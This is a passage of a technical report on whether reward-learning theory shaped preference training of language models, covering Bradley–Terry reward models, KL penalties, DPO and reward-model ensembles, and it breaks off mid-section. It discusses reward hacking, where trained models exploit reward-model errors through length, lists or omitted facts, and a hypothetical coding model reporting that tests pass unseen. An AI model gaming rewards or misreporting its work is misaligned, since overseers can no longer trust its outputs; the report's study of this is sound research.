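# The influence of reward-learning theory on preference training of frontier language models

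## What is preference training, and what does reward-learning theory say about it?

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers train it on judgements about which of its responses are better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used it for their models (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Reward-learning theory, which is older and more abstract, is the study of what an observer can infer about people's goals from their choices, and when that inference fails. Both fields involve inferring a numerical reward from human behaviour, so one would expect the theory to be relevant to the practice, but whether it ever changed the practice is a historical question.

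### From prompts to a trained model

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with governors, senators and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training that included preference training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

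*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI later used with small changes to train ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with sample answers to teach it to answer requests. For preference training, it then took about 33,000 prompts, most from customers and the rest from its own contractors, and had its models produce several responses to each. One of about 40 contract labellers ranked the responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairwise comparisons.

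The next step turns comparisons into scores. Developers take a language model, remove its last layer, and put in its place an output that gives a single number for a prompt and a response. This is the reward model. To fit it, they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

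$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other response, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function. If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. With scores of 2 and 1, a labeller who picks the first response adds 0.31 to this loss and one who picks the second adds 1.31, so surprising choices have more effect on the fitted scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and shifted the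 scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No labeller takes part at this point: OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for the step carried no human labels. That is where the danger lies, because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model under enough pressure will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this step. Liu and colleagues give the objective, written here with $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty:

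$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models agree.

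This objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. These are the reference model's probabilities, shifted towards responses with high scores. Suppose the reference model can write only two responses, with equal probability, and their scores are 2 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and at $\beta = 10$ only 52.5%. The size of the gap between the scores, relative to $\beta$, therefore matters here, but adding a constant to both scores still changes nothing.

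Developers have since varied nearly every part of this method. Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model. It inverts the solution above, so that the ratio of the trained model's probability of a response to the reference model's replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. AI feedback replaces the labeller with an AI judge. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a labeller or an AI judge uses to score a response. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as running a unit test or comparing a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

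A single training recipe can combine these methods. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used both verifiable rewards and scores from preference-based reward models. As of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Their developers have not released the full details, so any history of influence on frontier models must rely on what the companies chose to publish.

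### States, actions and whole responses

Theorists describe goals and choices with a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action, the environment moves to a next state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function attaches a number to the transition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a distribution over starting states and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it maps each state to a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results, and its return is the discounted total of the rewards along it,

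$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Lambert illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. If the room starts at 65°F and the heater warms it to 67, 69 and then 70, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$.

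If this thermostat measures whole degrees over a limited range, its reward function is a table with one entry for every combination of temperature, heater position and next temperature. Each entry can be changed without affecting the others. Much of reward-learning theory assumes this tabular setting, which has finitely many states and actions and an independent reward for each transition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines rewards on complete transitions, but notes that in practice people often let the reward depend on the state and action alone. In a neural reward model, by contrast, training that raises the score for one response will usually shift the scores for similar responses too.

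*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to fit a language model into this vocabulary. One treats the model as an agent that takes an action with each token. The other, used in the single-turn setting, treats the whole response as one action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

| | Token by token | Single-turn setting |
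|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The complete response |
| What happens next | The token joins the text | The episode ends |
| Reward | Possible at every token | One score for the whole response |
| Trajectory | The response, one token per step | One prompt and one response |

In practice, preference training uses both descriptions. OpenAI described InstructGPT's environment as a bandit, in which the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. But the learning algorithm OpenAI used works on individual tokens. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the usual implementation gives each token its share of the KL penalty and adds the reward model's score only at the last token. They call this a contradiction, but without discounting, a complete response receives the same total reward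 under either description.

The token view allows for rewards partway through a response, but comparisons of complete responses provide little information about them. For example, the token rewards in a three-token answer might be 0, 0 and 2, or 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The return is 2 in both cases, so the predicted preference over an answer with a return of 1 is 73% either way. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) nonetheless favours the token view, and counts rewards for single tokens as both the main difference between the two descriptions and an advantage. It also notes, as a subtler difference, that a policy over whole sentences does not capture how a language model writes one token after another.

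Generating text is a simple kind of decision process, even when each token is treated as a separate step. Appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so the only randomness comes from the prompt and the model's own sampling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) treats language models as one case of a wider class of problems with random starting states and deterministic steps. Theorems about environments that respond unpredictably may therefore have little relevance to a chatbot that answers one question. They may be more relevant to a model that runs code or browses the web, because it receives text it did not write.

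### From watching experts to comparing clips

Reward-learning theory began with demonstrations rather than comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave methods for doing this, first with a table of rewards over finitely many states and then for larger problems. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. To choose among the candidates, they used a rule of thumb that prefers the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

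About a decade later, two groups independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from comparisons, in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Language-model developers inherited the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint effort of OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards, while the agent trained on those same predictions. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach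 a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell but explain that they did not rely on demonstrations because people can recognise some behaviours they cannot demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body. Other researchers applied the method to text, first to continue passages in a given style and then to write summaries, and OpenAI followed their procedure to train InstructGPT. Over these years, the trajectory in effect shrank from a stretch of robot movement to a single reply.

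### Four questions about learned rewards

Degeneracy was the first sign that choices may not pin down a goal. Later theorists have worked on four separate questions of this kind.

Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data would determine the reward function. In preference training, the question is which reward functions would still fit all the answers if labellers compared every pair of responses arbitrarily many times. Skalse and colleagues study this question for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, and examine whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the reward's intended use.

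Misspecification occurs when labellers do not choose in the way the learning method assumes. For example, a tired contractor might click at random, or pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The question is how far the learned reward then drifts from what labellers want.

Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model. For example, two labellers may want opposite things from an answer about taxation, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not who is judging. It is then unclear what the single score it learns represents.

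Under partial observability, the labeller sees only part of what the model did. For example, a coding model might report that all tests pass, and the labeller reads the report without seeing the test log. Theorists want to know which behaviour training will reinforce when labellers can judge only what they see.

### How to tell influence from resemblance

This report uses four grades for claims that one of these lines of research changed how companies train their models. *Documented influence* means that a developer cites a theoretical result as a reason for a change in practice. *Possible influence* means that the practice came after the result and the developer cites the theory, but not as the reason for the practice. *Parallel development* means that the practice matches a result but came before it, or that developers adopted it for other stated reasons. *No visible effect* means that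 public documents show no matching change, or show a later match without citing the theory or giving a reason for the change.

Resemblance between theory and practice is not enough to show influence, because engineers often meet a problem before anyone proves a theorem about it. In 2017, for example, Christiano and colleagues dealt with the drifting zero point by rescaling their predicted rewards to an average of zero, and remarked that the data left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". In 2022, Skalse and colleagues published their general account of what trajectory comparisons leave undetermined, so it cannot have caused the earlier practice. Both have a simpler common source in the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, whose formula shows that only differences between rewards count.

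Even when the theory came first, that is weak evidence that it influenced the practice, because people also attach theoretical reasons to a practice afterwards. In their 2023 survey, Kaufmann and colleagues begin their list of the drawbacks of demonstrations with the fact that demonstrations do not generally identify the reward. That is a sound argument for collecting comparisons, but the 2017 paper argued for them because some behaviours are hard to demonstrate, and because comparisons are easy for people without expertise and take little human time. A reader who knew only the survey could easily credit the theory with a decision that engineers had made for practical reasons.

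The citation record supports the same conclusion. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the literature on RLHF hardly mentions inverse reinforcement learning, even though the two problems are closely related. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path by which a stable method emerged. But missing citations are weak evidence too, because a researcher who has read the theory can change a labelling interface without citing it, and companies leave much of their training unpublished. A low grade therefore means only that the public documents show no link, and there may still have been one.

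## Did identifiability results change how reward models are fitted?

Two reward functions can differ and still produce exactly the same choices. Whether the difference matters depends on what the developer does with the reward, and Skalse and colleagues built their theory of identifiability around that dependence. They describe a source of data as a function $f$, which takes a reward function and returns everything an observer would see with unlimited data of that kind. They describe a use of the reward as a function $g$, which might return the best policy. The data are sufficient for the use when, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

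$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

A developer does not need to recover the true reward if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. To check this, Skalse and colleagues catalogued which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged and which leave each kind of result unchanged. The condition holds if every change that leaves the developer's data unchanged also leaves the result they need unchanged.

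### What comparisons reveal about a reward

The most important change in the catalogue is potential shaping, which Ng and two co-authors described in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the thermostat example, the room warmed from 65°F to 67, 69 and 70, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 and, at $\gamma = 0.9$, a return of 1.71. Suppose the four temperatures have potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 0. The rewards become 0.8, 1.7 and −2. The return is $0.8 + 1.53 - 1.62 = 0.71$, which is 1 lower than before, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Every other route from 65 to 70 also loses 1, so a labeller who compares these routes by return would give the same answers under both rewards.

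How much of this freedom remains depends on what labellers compare. Skalse and colleagues assume that a labeller chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns in place of scores and a known level of noise. In their Theorem 3.8, labellers compare fragments of trajectories of any length. Unlimited comparisons then determine every reward except those of impossible transitions. The proof uses an odd comparison between a single transition and an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If $p$ is the chance that the labeller prefers the transition, its reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in units set by the noise. For example, a transition preferred to the empty fragment 73% of the time has a reward of 1.

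Real comparisons are less flexible than the theory assumes. When video clips are of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison, so Christiano and colleagues had to choose a zero point for the rewards even though their contractors compared fragments. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons of complete trajectories, each from one of the environment's starting states. By comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory, an observer can learn all returns relative to the reference, but not the reference's own return. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, as long as the potential is the same at every starting state. They also leave undetermined the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach.

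Both theorems depend on labellers making mistakes. Suppose an agent can have outcome B for certain, or a gamble that yields A 60% of the time and C otherwise. If A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the gamble is worth 1.2 on average, so the agent should take it. If the returns are 2, 1.5 and 0, it should take B. A labeller who never errs ranks A above B and B above C in both cases, so the answers show only the order of the returns. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks A over B 73% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so the difference between the returns can be calculated from these frequencies. Skalse and colleagues warn that this works only if the labeller's errors follow the assumed formula exactly and each comparison is repeated often enough to measure its frequency.

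They conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless when a developer computes an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only an order, which is not always enough to choose between gambles. Using a learned reward in a changed environment can cause separate problems.

### One free constant for each prompt

In the single-turn setting the theory becomes very simple. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends in a state whose potential must be zero. Potential shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(x)$ from the score of every response to prompt $x$. Writing $C(x)$ for $-\Phi(x)$, the new score is

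$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula whenever both responses answer the same prompt.

Comparing only answers to the same prompt leaves the reward less determined than in Theorem 3.9, which assumes that labellers also compare trajectories from different starting states. For a chatbot, that would mean asking whether an answer about tax law is better than an answer about baking bread. Developers rarely collect such comparisons, and OpenAI did not do so for InstructGPT. In a tabular setting with InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the theorem's data would leave one free constant, whereas OpenAI's kind of data would leave one per prompt. Connecting all the prompts would take at least 32,999 different cross-prompt pairs, each compared many times. A neural reward model has shared weights, so it cannot set 33,000 constants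 independently, but their values still depend on its starting weights and training procedure because the comparisons provide no evidence about them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) discusses whether cross-prompt comparisons would make reward models more effective, so researchers have at least considered collecting them.

For the main use of a reward model, the free constants are harmless. Adding $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt multiplies every weight in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective by the same factor:

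$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+C(x))/\beta} = e^{C(x)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) omits the prompt from its notation and writes the score as $r(y)$, which loses nothing as long as each prompt is a separate problem.

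Suppose the reference model writes three responses with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. The trained model then has these probabilities:

| Scores of the three responses | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 12, 11, 10 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 57% | 35% | 8% |

Adding 10 to all the scores has no effect. Doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error can correct for a wrong overall scale. The last row has the same order as the first but different spacing, and no choice of $\beta$ turns one into the other.

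*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order of the scores, because its purpose is to identify the good response. That holds if a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In training with a KL penalty, however, the spacing between scores determines how often the model writes the second-best response.

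### When the constants matter

Problems arise when a developer compares scores across prompts or with a fixed number. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 2, 1 and 0, those to another score 12, 11 and 10, and the developer keeps every response that scores above 1 as training data. The developer then keeps one response to the first prompt and all three to the second, even though the preference comparisons may give no reason to think the second set is better.

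Fixed penalties carry the same risk. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. (PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used there and for InstructGPT.) Their reward model gives a valid score only at a marker that ends the text, so they assigned −1 to summaries without the marker, as they suspect OpenAI had done. This is a penalty only if ordinary summaries score above −1. For one post, a summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.4 and the human-written reference summary scored −1.7, so a summary that never ended would have scored higher than either.

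Adding a constant to one model's scores can also change which response is chosen when a developer combines several reward models. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 0.5, and another scores them at 0 and 1. A cautious developer who uses the lower score for each response gets 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and picks B. If the second model's scores are both raised by 10, that model still prefers B by the same amount, but the lower scores are now 3 and 0.5, so the developer picks A. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because an added constant raises the average for A and B equally.

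Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, met this problem when they combined reward models. They point out that the Bradley–Terry model is "underdetermined" up to a constant for each prompt, and that medians and minimums across models are then meaningless. Their remedy was an extra term in the loss for each pair,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

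with $\eta = 0.01$. The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. A pair with a gap of 1 therefore settles near 0.5 and −0.5, and if the prompt has only that pair, the penalty can do this without changing the gap. This is the clearest case of a developer changing how it fits a reward model because of an identifiability problem. But Eisenstein and colleagues derive the problem directly from the Bradley–Terry formula. They cite a different paper by Skalse, on reward gaming, and not the one on invariances.

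### Why developers normalised their scores

Most developers who fixed the zero point gave reasons other than identifiability. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI normalised the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over responses from the original language model. OpenAI said it did this to keep the scale consistent across training, which mattered because it periodically retrained the reward model as new labels came in. In its 2020 work on summaries, it shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. It made a similar shift for InstructGPT in 2022, but gave a different reason, that the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward". That is an identifiability argument, but it is evident from the formula, and InstructGPT appeared at about the same time as the first version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues.

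These adjustments also resolve only a small part of what the theory leaves undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes earlier work as normalising rewards to an average of zero "for all x", which suggests a separate correction for each prompt. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the 2020 procedure, they computed one average over the whole dataset and built it into the reward model's last layer. This removes one constant but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

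Another reason to normalise rewards is to make reinforcement learning more stable. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. If three responses score 102, 101 and 100, a simple algorithm raises the probability of whichever one it samples, and favours the best response only on average, over many samples. Subtracting 101 changes the scores to 1, 0 and −1, so even a small sample shifts probability towards better responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives this reason for standardising rewards, explaining that a baseline does not change the order of responses but does change the variance of the updates and can make training unstable. The free constant can therefore hinder training even though it has no effect on the ideal solution. The same problem would arise without any ambiguity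 in the data, if the developer knew the true reward exactly and it happened to lie far from zero.

PPO can remove the constant that a reward model may add to every score for a prompt. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and subtracts the prediction. The value model can learn the constant because it takes the prompt as input. Group-relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1, has no value model. It samples a group of responses for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any constant for the prompt exactly. DeepSeek mainly wanted to save the memory and computation that a value model needs, but it also remarked that the method suits reward models trained on comparisons of responses to the same question. That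 remark is close to the theory, but it concerns how developers collect comparisons and isn't based on a theorem.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes more than identifiability requires. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do scores of 4, 2 and 0. The frequencies of noisy choices show how large the gaps between scores are for each prompt, but the division discards this before the language model can learn from it. If developers had been following the theory of Skalse and colleagues, they would have had a reason to keep that information.

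### A method that depends on the free constant

Direct preference optimisation makes use of the ambiguity. The expression that it puts in place of the score, written out in full, has a second term that depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the total of the weights over all possible responses to the prompt. Nobody can compute this total for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. But the term cancels when a developer takes the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If comparisons did determine the constant for each prompt, the method would have to account for $Z(x)$.

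The method spread quickly. Huang and colleagues list Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B among the larger models trained with it. They attribute the interest in such methods to memory use, since training with PPO usually means loading three or four models at once. A basic fact about identifiability made the method possible, but developers had a practical reason to adopt it. That fact depends only on the Bradley–Terry formula and the exact solution, not on the results on trajectories.

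Methods that were equivalent in theory did not perform equally well either. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and models using direct preference optimisation on the same comparisons in the same order, at three model sizes and with four random seeds. The scores implied by direct preference optimisation predicted held-out human choices less accurately at all three sizes. They suggest one possible cause is that an ordinary reward model can easily change a score through its last layer, whereas direct preference optimisation has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

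### Margins and ratings

Other changes in fitting concern the size of the gaps. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its labellers recorded how much better the preferred response was as well as which one they preferred. Meta then subtracted a margin $m$ inside the loss, larger for clearer preferences:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Adding a margin to the loss widens the gaps between rewards but does not determine their zero point, because a constant added to every reward for the same prompt still cancels. If 73% of labellers prefer one response, the ordinary loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1. With a margin of 1 on every judgement, whichever response the labeller preferred, it is lowest at a gap of about 1.6.

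Identifiability theory can explain why the margin might help. The theorems recover the size of the reward gap between two responses from how often labellers disagree, which requires many judgements of the same pair. In InstructGPT's data, one labeller ranked the responses to each prompt, so the rate of disagreement on a given pair usually couldn't be observed. Asking a labeller how strong their preference is gives similar information from a single judgement. But Meta justified the margin by the measured accuracy of its reward models, and it dropped the term for Llama 3 in 2024 because the gains had shrunk as its dataset grew. Research on margins has continued, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) still presents the plain Bradley–Terry loss as the common starting point.

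Ratings offer another way to avoid the free constant. A labeller can rate each response separately, on a scale from poor to excellent, and the developer can train the reward model to predict the rating. Skalse and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which an observer sees the exact return of every trajectory. In the single-turn setting, such labels determine the score exactly. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this advantage also appears in practice, since reward models trained on labels for individual responses can be combined without adjustment.

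Taken literally, this would favour ratings over comparisons and leave no reason to collect both. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources helps when each determines something that the other doesn't, but exact ratings already determine everything that comparisons do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia collected comparisons for responses that already had ratings, so that it could fit both kinds of reward model to matched data. Its stated motive was that earlier tests of the two approaches had used unmatched data. Neither approach was clearly better, and Nvidia's strongest reward model combined them. The benefit of combining them must have come from something outside the idealised theory, such as the different mistakes people make when they rate and when they compare.

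### Reward models that agree in training and diverge later

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what comparisons leave undetermined. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then trained each copy five times on the same labelled data with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. The first two tasks used human comparisons, and the news task used labels for individual examples.

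On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models predicted human choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models. On the assistant task, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

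The models often chose different responses when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to pick the best of many. Two of the largest models with different pretraining seeds picked the same Reddit summary 78% of the time when given two, but only 26% of the time when given 64. With 64 summaries, models that shared a pretraining seed agreed 43% of the time, and random picks would agree less than 2% of the time. Each model also scored its own selections higher than other models did. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that selected it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to models with a different one. About a quarter of the apparent improvement over a random summary therefore disappeared when models with different pretraining did the scoring.

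A constant added for each prompt can't explain this disagreement, since adding the same number to every response's score doesn't change which response ranks first. The models disagree about the differences in score between responses, which unlimited comparisons of every pair would have determined. A limited set of comparisons allows many ways of scoring unfamiliar responses, and different pretraining leads to different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. Skalse and colleagues leave finite data to future work, so developers could not have learned of this problem from their theorems. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* comes closer to addressing it by bounding the error of Bradley–Terry reward models fitted to limited data.

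Google's remedy was to combine five reward models in an ensemble, which worked best when the five had different pretraining seeds. With the largest models, the summary chosen from 64 candidates for a Reddit post beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90.0% when it was chosen by the average score of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may share the errors of the models it evaluated. Ensembles also beat single models when a separate language model was prompted to act as the judge, although the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task when the system selected from 32 responses.

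Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The table gives the larger reward model's average scores on the assistant task when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against the smallest reward models and weakened the KL penalty. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Strength of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
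|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, a weaker penalty made the responses worse throughout this range. An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the weakest penalty Google tried, the smallest models produced poor results on Reddit summaries in every combination.

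An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members disagree, and all the members shared some errors. During training for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%. In the human comparison data it was roughly 8%, with lists equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. In each case every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. The models had been pretrained on different samples of the same text, which evidently gave them similar biases, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

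### How much the theory changed

Recent academic accounts describe nearly the same fitting method that OpenAI used in 2022. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the canonical one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard pipelines as fitting reward models by maximum likelihood to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) adds that developers normalise the reward model's outputs for stability, but it takes its description of the method from work published between 2019 and 2022. These accounts are good evidence of what researchers regard as standard, but they only weakly indicate what a frontier developer does in 2026.

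On the public record, I rate the influence of identifiability results on how developers fit reward models as *parallel development*. OpenAI fixed the zero point in 2019 and 2020, before Skalse and colleagues published their general theory, and gave stable scales as a reason. Developers based later changes on memory use and measured accuracy. Google's penalty for its ensembles would count as *documented influence* if the underdetermination of the Bradley–Terry model were a result of reward-learning theory, but that fact is as old as the formula. Google also used the penalty in an experiment with reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. The theorems on potential shaping and trajectories have had *no visible effect* on fitting.

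The theory gave little reason to fit reward models differently for a developer who trains a model on one prompt at a time with a KL penalty, because the constants that comparisons leave undetermined do not change the ideal result. The failures that Google measured came from too few comparisons and from errors that the reward models shared. An analysis that assumes unlimited data and correct labels does not cover either cause.

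## Did misspecification results change how labelling error is handled?

The identifiability theorems assume that labellers choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, but real labellers get tired, skim long answers and read the same instruction in different ways. Inferring a reward from choices requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's choices follow from what they want, and no simple model is quite true. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

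### When a wrong assumption does no harm

Write $R^*$ for a person's true reward, $g$ for the way their behaviour really depends on it, and $f$ for the way an observer assumes it does. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward $R_H$ that would explain the behaviour if the assumption were correct:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The behavioural model is misspecified when $f$ and $g$ differ. Skalse and Abate call it robust to the difference if the observer always ends up with a reward equivalent to the true one anyway. That is, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

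$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \implies R_1 \equiv R_2$$

They also require that the observer would reach an equivalent reward if the assumption were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way the assumption rules out. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to put all policies in the same order.

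An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no margin for error under either standard. Such an observer treats whatever the person does as the best thing to do, and so infers a goal that includes the person's mistakes.

Boltzmann-rational behaviour allows for mistakes. A person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}$$

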